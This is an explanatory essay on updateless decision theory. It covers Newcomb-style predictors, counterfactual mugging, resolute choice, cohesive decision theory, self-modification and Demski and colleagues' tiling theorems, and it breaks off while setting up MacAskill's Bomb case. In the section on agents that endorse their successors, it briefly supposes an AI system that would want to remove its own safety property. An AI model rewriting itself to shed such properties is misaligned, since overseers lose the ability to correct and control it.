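The entries for updateless causal decision theory are based on the assumption that the agent's rule causes the prediction. Cooper and colleagues point out that whether it does depends on the earlier standpoint from which the agent plans. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist planning at any time after birth would still take both boxes, because its plan would come too late to affect the prediction. An evidential agent doesn't have this problem, because its policy is evidence about the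 prediction no matter when the predictor made it.

Agents can therefore agree to judge by the prior and still choose differently. Another example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) argues that an updateless agent that enjoys smoking should smoke. On his reading, the lesion has partly determined the agent's code, and the agent should ignore that influence when deciding what its code should be. A commenter who otherwise praised the post said this reframing seemed like cheating.

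Functional decision theory also needs an account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave a different output. Schwarz, a critic of the theory, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose something impossible. If the theory recommends one box, it could not have recommended two, any more than a correct sum could have had a different answer. The theory still needs a way to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* acknowledges that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals exists. An updateful agent with the same notion of logical consequences would face this problem too, so the problem doesn't count specifically against using the prior.

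### When updating gives the same answer

Updateless and updateful agents respond to evidence in the same way in most situations, not only under Good's assumptions. To see why, take one history h that has some chance of arising, and compare policies that differ only in what they prescribe at h and afterward. Suppose two conditions hold:

- The probability of reaching h is the same under all these policies.
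- In branches that don't pass through h, the payoff is the same under all these policies.

The expected value of a policy π under the prior then splits into two parts:

V(π) = P(h) × E[u | h, π] + K

P(h) is the prior probability of reaching h. E[u | h, π] is the expected utility of following π from there, calculated with probabilities conditional on h. K is the total contribution of the branches that don't reach h. Since P(h) and K are the same for all the policies being compared, the policy with the highest V also has the highest E[u | h, π], which is the quantity an updateful agent maximises. The argument doesn't cover histories with zero prior probability, because what a policy prescribes there doesn't affect its score.

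cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, makes the same point in words. Worlds where the agent has different information, and which its decision can't affect, contribute only a constant to the sum. The agent takes account of what it knows simply by choosing an act for the history it is in.

The result also covers agents that make many choices. An agent's earlier acts may affect which histories arise later, but once it reaches h, those acts are the same under every policy it is comparing. AlephNeil notes that an agent that forgets nothing, in a world containing only its own choices and chance events, can start with its last possible choices and work backward, updating as usual. This method fails if the agent forgets, because it may face what looks like the same history twice in one life, and its policy must then give the same instruction both times. An agent that lives long enough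 to lose its records might have this problem.

Dai gives an example using an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent must give the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule rewards accurate probabilities. The agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out, and never explicitly updates. The best function divides the number of red balls left by the total number left. It starts at 1/2, then gives 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, just as Bayesian updating would.

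A predictor can make K depend on the act the policy assigns to h. For the farmer, let h be the history in which its land holds. Shipping adds 0.5 × (−10) = −5 to the first part of V. But the farmer receives grain in the other branch only if it would have shipped in this one, so shipping also raises K from 0 to 25. An updateful farmer that has seen its land hold compares acts by the first part only.

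If the neighbour would have sent grain whatever it forecast, K is 25 for every policy that accepts grain. "Keep, accept" then scores 25 and "ship, accept" scores 20, so an updateless farmer keeps its grain. The promise itself adds nothing to either score, so a defence of keeping the pact here would need another reason, such as the value the farmer places on keeping its word.

The other condition fails if the policy changes how likely the agent is to reach h. *UDT1.01* describes a homeowner whose house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. An honest predictor sends a letter asking for $100 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter when there are no termites, so the expected loss is 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199. A homeowner who would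 refuse gets it only when there are termites, so the expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000 = $100.

An evidential decision theorist that updates on the letter will pay, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. An updateless agent refuses, because a policy of paying makes the letter much more likely to arrive but doesn't affect whether there are termites. So an updateless agent doesn't always pay someone who makes accurate forecasts.

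### Changing the agent's beliefs instead

A causal decision theorist might be able to follow the policy that is best *ex ante* while still updating. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the simulation argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem works in general, that is, whether this policy can be rational under causal decision theory for an agent with suitable self-locating beliefs. These beliefs are probabilities about where in the world the agent is and which copy of itself it might be.

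In this model, the agent chooses a policy that may be random, such as cooperating with probability 0.8. The world also contains dependants, whose behavior depends on that policy. A dependence function gives the probability of each act by a dependant for every policy the agent might have. A policy counts as approved only if an agent that expects to follow it sees no causal benefit in doing something else.

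Cooper and colleagues found that self-locating beliefs can always be chosen to make causal decision theory compatible with the best *ex ante* policy, as long as the dependence functions are differentiable (roughly, smooth). If the functions are continuous but not smooth, a series of simulation models can come as close as desired. But in some problems the functions are discontinuous, so a tiny change in the agent's policy can produce a sudden jump in how something else behaves. They show that in some of these problems, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes causal decision theory always compatible with the best *ex ante* policy.

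Even when the method works, the best policy may be only one of several that the agent could settle on. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to testify against the other. Theodora makes the choice twice while on a drug that stops her forming new memories, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as following the majority of three simulated Dorotheas five times in six. The two choices involve six simulated Dorotheas in total, and there is one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6 in 7 chance of being simulated.

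With these beliefs, causal decision theory permits three policies: always defecting, with an *ex ante* value of about 2.08; cooperating with probability about 0.36, with a value of about 1.68; and cooperating with probability about 0.88, with a value of about 2.19. The last is the best available policy and the middle one is the worst. An updateless agent would choose the best policy directly, while a causal decision theorist needs some further reason to settle on it.

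The results assume that the agent can randomise, that the problem eventually ends, and that dependants' acts at different times are statistically independent once the policies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues show that the results need this independence assumption. They measure *ex ante* value evidentially, by conditioning on the agent's policy. Their main model also gives the agent the same policy in every state, so it doesn't represent an agent that responds differently to different observations, and therefore doesn't directly cover counterfactual mugging.

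### The cost of a long horizon

Listing every policy quickly becomes impossible as an agent's life gets longer. Suppose an agent makes ten observations, each with two possible results, and then chooses between two acts. It could face any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. A policy assigns one of the two acts to each history, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. One more observation doubles the number of histories and squares the number of policies. This count leaves out any choices the agent makes along the way.

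*UDT1.01* gives the general formula for the number of policies, which is about |A|^(|O|ⁿ) for |O| possible observations at each step, |A| possible acts and n steps. The agent also needs time to evaluate each policy.

When the agreement result holds, the agent can choose separately for each history, evaluating 2,048 pairs of histories and acts instead of 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. It could also wait to see which history it is in, and then compare only two acts. So if an updateless agent knows that nobody is predicting it, it can update as a shortcut.

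No such shortcut works for every possible environment. *UDT1.01* points out that for any policy, there is a conceivable environment that gives a good outcome only to agents with exactly that policy and a terrible one to all others. An agent that gives weight to all such environments cannot rule out a policy without checking it. Its prior would also need an enormous amount of information to describe how each environment responds to each policy. *UDT1.01* criticizes discussions of updateless choice for putting all this information into the problem description without explaining where it came from. It proposes considering only environments with enough structure for an agent to learn about them, including by finding out which commitments produce good results. It acknowledges the objection that this sounds like updating.

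An updateful agent whose only remaining choice is whether to keep a commitment needs to evaluate just two acts. An updateless agent may need to know which policy was best across many lives it never had. McAllister notes that the agent doesn't have to repeat the calculation if it remembers the best mapping. In the example with ten observations, it could store that mapping in 1,024 bits, one for each history. The hard part is finding the mapping early in life, when the agent has the least experience reasoning about such problems.

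### Dai's later doubts

Dai tried to address some of the computational problems. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses what to output, but other agents may also react to how long it thinks. In January 2011, he sketched UDT2, in which an agent chooses what program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. When he later reposted the idea, he wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that he is not sure updateless decision theory is even on the right track. He suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which promoted functional decision theory, might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory. He knew of no definitive solution to any of the problems on his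 list:

- *Values that refer to oneself.* An updateless agent's utility function takes no account of which person, copy or branch the agent is, but people seem to care especially about themselves.
- *Commitment races.* Agents may gain by binding themselves before others do, and this problem extends to the order in which they work out logical facts. There is no clear way to make an agent updateless about logic.
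- *Copies and observers.* Updateless decision theory treats different ways of reasoning about one's place among many observers as different preferences. Dai asks whether that is right, and where the preferences would come from.
- *Mixed populations.* A few causal decision theorists may do better than the updateless agents around them.
- *Game theory.* Interactions between several agents are generally more confusing under this approach than under causal decision theory.
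- *Human reasoning.* The theory assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which people cannot do.
- *Logical counterfactuals.* It isn't clear how to define what would follow from a different output, or whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

In the problem of mixed populations, one causal decision theorist lives among many updateless agents, and nobody knows which one it is. Randomly chosen pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The updateless agents cooperate because they are probably facing their own kind, while the causal decision theorist defects and does better than they do. In a comment left on cousin_it's post thirteen years after it appeared, Dai says that this doesn't necessarily make updateless theories wrong. But he asks how people can know that they aren't in the causal decision theorist's position, which would give them reason to be careful not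 to become updateless.

The same comment discusses a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. A UDT 1.1 agent may work out the prediction by simulating the predictor, treat the result as a known fact, and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this in general terms and leave the opaque box empty. The agent loses the million dollars because UDT 1.1 has no rule against thinking too long. Treating the calculated result as known is also a form of updating, which UDT 1.1 rules out for observations but not for calculations.

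Self-regarding values raise a problem for the formula even when the agent has unlimited computing power. A commenter under *SUDT* observes that two copies of a selfish person would each care more about themselves than the other, while two copies of an updateless agent would care equally about both. Another suggests that a decider may care only about outcomes in the world it knows it is in. In the biased-coin example, such a decider would say "heads" once it had seen heads, because it wouldn't care what would have happened on tails.

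*SUDT* replies that an agent's values are part of the decision problem and that a decision theory shouldn't dictate them. The paper concedes that if an agent gives the same fixed utility to every outcome in worlds it doesn't experience, the formula leads to the same choice as updating would, but resists the suggestion that people's values are really like this. Its author says that if he learned he didn't consciously exist but could still affect the real world, he would still care what happened there. The paper adds that when a choice determines whether the agent will exist at all, the decision depends on the value the agent gives to outcomes in which it doesn't exist, and nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that value.

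The farmer cares only about its own stores. The table of policies includes the 50 units of grain it would have received if its land had failed. If those stores still matter to the farmer once it knows that its land has held, the best policy is to ship. If only the stores it actually has can matter, the calculation excludes the 50 units, and the best policy under the same formula is to keep the grain.

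## Why an earlier plan might govern a later choice

The updateless formula identifies the policy that was best according to the agent's prior. An agent that has since learned more still needs a reason to follow that policy. Most of the reasons philosophers and economists have offered come from studying agents that make a plan and later want to abandon it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

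In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz distinguished agents that don't foresee their own changes of mind (naive agents) from agents that foresee them and plan around them (sophisticated agents). The philosopher Edward McClennen discusses this distinction in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and defends a third kind of agent, which keeps to its plan (a resolute agent). Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) uses an urn and a coin to compare sophisticated and resolute choice. The example below keeps his structure but adds a naive agent and uses illustrative sums.

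An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds. It values a ticket that pays $100 on red at $33.33, the average payout, but it values a similar ticket on black or one on yellow at only $20 each.

The agent must first go up or down. If it goes down, it gets $1, plus $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. If it goes up, it sees how the coin lands and then picks one of two tickets. The red ticket pays $100 if the ball is red. The mixed ticket pays $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is black after heads or yellow after tails.

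| Plan | Value before the toss | Value once the coin has landed |
|---|---|---|
| Go up, take the mixed ticket | $35.33 | $22 |
| Go down | $34.33 | $21 |
| Go up, take the red ticket | $33.33 | $33.33 |

Before the toss, the mixed ticket has a known one-in-three chance of winning the $100, however many of the sixty balls are black. Once the coin has landed heads, the same ticket is a bet on black alone, and the agent would rather bet on red.

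A naive agent goes up, intending to take the mixed ticket, but switches to red when it sees the coin and ends up with the plan it ranked last. A sophisticated agent works backward from its final choice. It foresees that it would switch to red, so it values going up at $33.33 and goes down instead. A resolute agent goes up and takes the mixed ticket as planned.

The sophisticated agent gets exactly $1 less than the resolute one, whatever the results of the coin and the ball. Decision theorists call a plan dominated if another available plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. The sophisticated agent has chosen a dominated plan even though it foresaw everything correctly.

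An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning avoids this trap. However many black balls it expects, after seeing heads it still wants the ticket it planned to take in that case. Jaffray points out that such an agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best when it has to act. Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice then lead to the same acts. But in counterfactual mugging they can differ even for this agent, because the predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a branch it may never reach.

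People sometimes act resolutely. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. This suggests that people can follow a plan even after they come to prefer something else, but it doesn't show whether they should.

### What binding costs

An agent that expects to abandon a good plan may be able to pay for an outside device that holds it to the plan. The sophisticated agent with the urn would pay up to $1 for a device that made it take the mixed ticket. In counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent would pay up to $450 before the toss for a contract that forced it to pay on heads.

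A device that removes options has drawbacks besides its fee. It also removes the agent's ability to respond to news. The settler in the valley could leave at a payoff of −30 and was about to receive a free survey. Losing the exit would lower the expected value of the settlement from 35 to 10. Devices also fail if the enforcer disappears or stops caring, which becomes more likely the longer the commitment has to last. An agent can sign a contract only before the event, and only for situations it has thought of.

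An agent could change itself instead of hiring an enforcer. A person might learn to hate breaking promises, and a machine might rewrite its own code. The change needs no third party and stays with the agent. But it may also apply in cases the agent never considered, where keeping the plan is a mistake, and the agent may no longer be able or willing to undo the change. It also can't influence anyone who has already made a forecast.

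Resolve alone requires nothing in advance and leaves every option open, so it fails whenever the agent later reconsiders and acts on its new judgement. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that resolve can't help an agent that follows standard decision theory. Such an agent would do what the theory recommends without resolving to, and it can't carry out any other plan without ceasing to follow the theory. So an agent can rely on resolve only if it can rationally keep to a plan when, by its current beliefs, breaking the plan has a higher expected value.

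### Consistency and sure loss

One argument that an earlier plan can govern a later choice is based on what happens to agents that choose one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to a computer he prefers. He starts with C and $100. After three swaps he has C again, but only $97. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that something is wrong with Alex's preferences.

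An updateful agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have circular preferences, so this money pump doesn't work on it. It also doesn't suffer a sure loss by refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging, because refusing leaves it better off if the coin lands heads.

But an updateful agent takes a sure loss if, before the toss, it spends $50 on a contract that binds it to pay on heads. It ends up with −$150 on heads and $950 on tails. An agent that could simply resolve to pay would have −$100 on heads and $1,000 on tails, so the updateful agent is $50 poorer either way. Like the sophisticated agent with the urn, which gives up $1, it loses money because it can't trust itself.

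Causal decision theorists can suffer a sure loss even when they learn nothing between their choices. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz examines a case from Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 only if a very reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take just the opaque box. Before anyone opens that box, the agent must also bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

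| Choices | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Since the agent trusts the predictor, it will bet "right" whichever boxes it took. Whatever the forecast was, it then gets $50 less than it would have got by making the opposite choice of boxes and betting "wrong". Ahmed uses the case against a common argument for taking two boxes, that an agent shouldn't choose an act it knows will leave it worse off than some identifiable alternative. He argues that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts, where causal decision theory violates it.

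Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, the agent choosing between boxes can't also choose its later bet, and by the time it bets, it can't change what it did with the boxes. On this view, judging whole plans is a mistake because it treats the agent as controlling acts that it doesn't control.

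This reply works for an agent that cannot settle its later choices in advance. If an agent's resolutions reliably determine what it does, the better plan is available to it, and choosing one step at a time leads to a sure loss it could have avoided. So the argument gives an agent a good reason to want to be able to keep its plans. That reason is much weaker for an agent that has reached its last choice, because it is then too late to avoid a loss by planning differently.

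### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a case in which being able to keep a plan saves the agent's life. A hitchhiker with no cash is stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people offers a lift to town, but only to someone who will pay, say, $1,000 on arrival. Once there, the driver has no way to collect the money.

An updateful agent that has reached town will keep its money, because it is already safe and would gain nothing by paying. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, and the driver predicts correctly with probability p whether or not the hitchhiker would pay. A hitchhiker who would pay can then expect p × $999,000, while one who wouldn't can expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Being willing to pay is better if p is more than about 50.03 per cent.

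The hitchhiker is a more persuasive example than counterfactual mugging because the person who pays is also the person who benefits. A hitchhiker who pays the driver is alive and $999,000 ahead, while someone who pays in the mugging has lost $100 and will never see the prize. Even a person who doesn't care what would have happened in other branches can see why it is good to be a hitchhiker who pays.

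But the hitchhiker is saved by being someone who will pay, and the payment comes after the rescue. If the driver sometimes misjudges who will pay, a hitchhiker who reaches town and can walk away would be $1,000 richer for doing so. Parfit accepted that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. On that view, the hitchhiker should become a person who pays, even though paying will still be irrational when the time comes.

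Defending the payment itself requires a further premise, such as that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational for the agent to acquire. David Gauthier defended a view of this kind. People who accept the premise will think it rational to pay the driver. Those who reject it can still agree that the hitchhiker was rational to acquire the disposition in the desert, but think that paying in town is a mistake.

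### Cooperation among successive selves

In defending resolute choice, McClennen treats an agent as several selves, each making the decisions for a time. In a passage that Jaffray quotes, he describes an agent that can achieve "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The arrangement should be good for each self, and no self has to obey an earlier one merely because it came first.

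In the urn example, cooperation benefits every self. Before the toss, the agent values the resolute plan at $35.33 and going down at $34.33. After the toss, it values the mixed ticket at $22, while going down would have left it with something worth $21. The later self would do even better by switching to red, but if the earlier self had expected that switch, it would have gone down and left the later self with the $21 option.

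An agent's later self gains by switching once the earlier one has gone up, and game theory's solution for players who can't rely on one another is sophisticated choice. But Jaffray argues that an agent's successive selves should find it easier to cooperate than strangers would, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

The selves can also cooperate to different degrees. In what Jaffray calls justifiable choice, each self picks whichever act it likes from those that belong to at least one undominated plan. This prevents money pumps and keeps the agent from paying to avoid information. But Jaffray shows that it doesn't prevent every dominated plan, because acts that each belong to some undominated plan can combine into a dominated one. To rule that out, the selves have to defer to one another more.

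McClennen's argument supports paying in counterfactual mugging only in some circumstances. If the agent would otherwise have bought the $50 contract, resolve leaves it $50 better off whether the coin lands heads or tails, so every self has reason to welcome being resolute. If nobody is selling contracts, an agent that can't trust itself gets nothing either way. The self that sees heads then loses $100 by cooperating, and the only self that would gain, the one that sees tails, doesn't exist. Similarly, the farmer whose land has held has to make a sacrifice for a nonexistent self whose land failed.

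### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Defenders of standard decision theory have a simpler response, which is to blame all of these losses on the agent's inability to bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave this response in 2004, and Meacham argues against it using one of their own examples.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any one piece gains her something and can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. So she takes every piece and ends up with −9, although she knew from the start that this would happen.

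If Eve could bind herself, she could commit to taking the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden with almost the whole apple. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that decision theory is not to blame for her trouble. This relies on what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, the claim that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem. Omniscience would help Eve too, but that doesn't excuse a theory that leads people who aren't omniscient to choose badly. Eve's inability to bind herself would be a reasonable excuse if no rule could save her without binding, but Meacham gives one that can.

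His rule, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every combination of credences, utilities and available acts that the agent might have. Its score is

CoEU(S) = Σ_w ic(w : S) iu(w)

Here iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for world w, and ic(w : S) is its initial probability for w, supposing that it follows S. The supposition can be evidential or causal. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act it prescribes for the present situation. The rule is very close to the updateless formula, although Meacham doesn't treat the agent as an algorithm.

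McClennen's approach appeals to a plan the agent adopted. Cohesive decision theory requires no promise, plan or unusual willpower, so it applies to someone who first hears about the mugging after the coin has landed.

Meacham considers the obvious objection that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objector is assuming the theory in dispute. If the objector is asking why anyone should believe the cohesive rule, he answers that we should believe it to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

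That is a fair reply to the charge of incoherence, but it makes the case for the rule depend on intuitions about examples, and not all of those intuitions favour the rule. Meacham himself describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at a bar but expects to drink if they go. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the cohesive rule they should go. A sophisticated agent would allow for its own weakness and stay at home. A long-lived agent faces the same difficulty when its best plan depends on steps that its later selves probably won't take.

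### Agents that rewrite themselves

Meacham also asks, as Brian Skyrms did in 1982, whether a decision theory would recommend itself to an agent choosing which theory to follow. He considers agents that expect to update correctly, keep the same utilities and follow their chosen theory without lapses. Even for these agents, causal and evidential decision theory sometimes recommend following a different theory. Eve, for example, would do better by following a rule that stops her at a hundred pieces, and she can work this out in advance using causal decision theory.

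Supporters of updateless choice argue from self-modification. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that a perfect predictor will examine it on Tuesday and present Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday so that it will take only the opaque box, the predictor will put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise the agent will get $1,000. The change gains the agent $999,000, so causal decision theory itself recommends it. An agent that expects many such predictors has reason to make one general change that covers them all.

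But if the predictor examined the agent on Sunday, nothing the agent does on Monday can affect the contents of the box. A causal decision theorist will therefore leave itself disposed to take both boxes in that game. After the change, it keeps useful plans when the predictor studied it after Monday, and behaves as before when the predictor relied on older information. In Meacham's most extreme version, as with the prediction from DNA, a causal decision theorist can never bind itself early enough.

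An evidential decision theorist would bind itself to take one box even then, but whether it binds itself still depends on what it already knows. Before the coin toss, it would rewrite itself to pay $100 if the coin lands heads. Once it has seen heads, it would not, because rewriting itself to pay for that toss would only be evidence that it is about to lose $100.

The self-modification argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than updateless choice. It gives an agent reason, judged by its current beliefs, to start keeping plans now, but not to go back to a prior it has already replaced. If the farmer had rewritten itself before learning about its land, it would ship the grain. If it considers the change only after learning this, its current beliefs give it no reason to rewrite itself for the sake of this shipment.

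### Agents that endorse their successors

Updateful agents may have reason to rewrite themselves, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove in *Understanding Trust* that updateless agents have reason to stay as they are. Their motivation is partly practical, since a safety property of an AI system is of limited use if the system would want to remove it.

They treat an agent at different moments of decision as separate parties. One party trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other, where the possible modifications have to be specified in advance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later selves in this sense, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

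Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, which here means that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on whether the agent modified itself to produce it. For any policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and, by fairness, has the same expected utility. So a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It might be indifferent, but it would not pay for the change, while an updateful agent facing the mugging might pay hundreds of dollars to modify itself.

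Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in a single calculation and so never has to trust a later self to make a decision. They want a result that is consistent with what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

UDT 1.0 chooses each act separately, so it may not know what it will do later. It can also settle into a poor combination of acts, as the copies did when each expected the other to choose A, and it would then have reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. One theorem rules this out by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable,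 because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good.

Another theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces that assumption with five others:

- Each self-modifying act changes exactly one of the agent's other responses and can't force a further modification.
- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway, with an act in place of the modification that looks the same from outside.
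- When the agent supposes that it will pick the best response to some situation, without knowing which response that is, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew.
- The response that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with the agent's best unmodified act elsewhere.
- The agent knows that it will choose by the rules of UDT 1.0, even if it doesn't know which acts those rules will select.

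Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it concludes this by reasoning about how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weak points. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also needs an agent that can reason about its own expectations without contradiction, which is itself a difficult problem.

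These theorems support the claim that updateless agents are stable, under conditions that real agents may not meet. They don't show that the agents choose well, because an updateless agent judges itself and its successors by the same prior and so can endorse its successors even if that prior is badly wrong. Learning that an updateless agent endorses its successors doesn't give an updateful agent a reason to become updateless, unless it also expects to meet predictors.

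### A theory of commitment

A recent proposal treats updateless decision theory as a theory of commitment, to be used alongside an ordinary theory of rational choice. The aim is to keep the benefits of updateless choice without claiming that paying the mugger is rational.

The proposal starts from cases where everyone agrees that binding oneself is a good idea. Suppose a near-perfect predictor knows an embarrassing secret and could demand $100 to keep quiet. Making the threat is slightly bad for the predictor, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Someone who has already committed to refusing will almost never be threatened. There are too many situations like this to prepare for each one separately, so the proposal recommends a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Since the commitment can affect only forecasts that others make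 after it, an agent should make it as soon as possible.

An agent that has made this commitment pays Parfit's driver, refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. It can agree with its critics that, by its current beliefs, paying the mugger is a pure loss. It pays because it committed itself earlier, with good reason. Under the proposal, the agent keeps its commitment even when the result is terrible, as in a case known as Bomb, where keeping it means certain death.

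The general commitment also needs to specify what "would have been good" means. Demski and colleagues give an example in which the best policy depends on this. A predictor plays counterfactual mugging for $10 and $100 with a coin of unknown bias, and first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the best policy is to use them to estimate the bias, and to pay unless the chance of heads is above 10 in 11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the practice tosses show. So a sensible commitment doesn't always require the agent to ignore evidence, and how the agent should treat a piece of evidence depends on whether the predictor's forecast takes it into account.

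This reading removes part of the academic objection. Critics of functional decision theory say that it calls plainly harmful acts rational, and the commitment theorist no longer makes that claim. The two sides can agree that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, and that someone who pays gives up $1,000 and gets nothing further in return. Their remaining disagreement on that point is mostly about the word "rational".

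A commitment that changes the agent so thoroughly that it can't refuse is a form of self-modification and has the same limits. If the agent can still refuse, it may ask why it should keep the commitment now that doing so only costs it money. The proposed reason is loyalty to one's past self. Some agents care about that, but it gives the others no reason to pay.

The change of description also matters for agents that never committed themselves. Under cohesive decision theory, they should pay the mugger anyway, because they would have committed to paying if they had been able to. A theory of commitment can recommend that they commit themselves from now on, but that gives them no reason to hand over the $100 if they have already seen the coin land heads.

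## Keeping a commitment when nothing more can be gained

People who keep a promise against their immediate interest can usually expect to benefit later, because others will trust them again. An agent making its last choice no longer has this reason to keep a promise, and in some situations the reason disappears long before then.

### The last round

Suppose the farmer and its neighbour face exactly ten more harvests, and both know this. Each year one of their two harvests fails, and either is equally likely to fail. As before, a shipment lowers the sender's payoff by 10 and raises the receiver's by 50. Neither can forecast what the other will do, and each cares only about its own stores.

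In the tenth year, whoever has grain gains nothing by sending it, because there is no later year in which the other could return the favour. Both can foresee this in the ninth year, so they know that sending grain then won't bring any help in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year and every earlier one, so nobody ever sends grain. Game theorists call this backward induction. A pact that both sides kept would be worth an expected 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 20 a year to each, so each loses an expected 200 over the ten years.

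This changes if nobody knows which year will be the last, because there is then no final year from which to reason backward. Suppose that after each year there is a chance q of another, and that each side sends grain until the other refuses once, then never sends again. A farmer who sends a shipment now gives up 10 but keeps the pact going. The expected number of further years is q/(1 − q), and the pact's future is worth 20q/(1 − q). Sending is worthwhile if that is more than 10, which requires q to be above one third. The future is worth 180 if q is 90 per cent, but only about 0.2 if q is 1 per cent, in which case a selfish farmer will keep its grain.

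Backward induction also requires each side to be sure that the other is selfish. If the neighbour might be someone who keeps promises even with nothing to gain, a selfish farmer may benefit from imitating such a person for a while, though not in the final year.

This reason no longer applies to the farmer that knows its land will never fail. The next shipment is its last important decision, and even if more years followed, it would never need its neighbour's grain.

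The ten-year pact can still work if each side can predict the other perfectly and sends grain only to someone who would send it every year, including the last. Two agents with that policy can each expect 200. But whichever of them has grain in the tenth year loses 10 by sending it and has nothing left to gain.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which an agent that keeps to such a policy dies. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

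A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to see which of two boxes, Left or Right, it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. She made one error in every trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life and is the only person remaining in the universe. It will never meet another agent, and no one has predicted or will predict any of its other choices.

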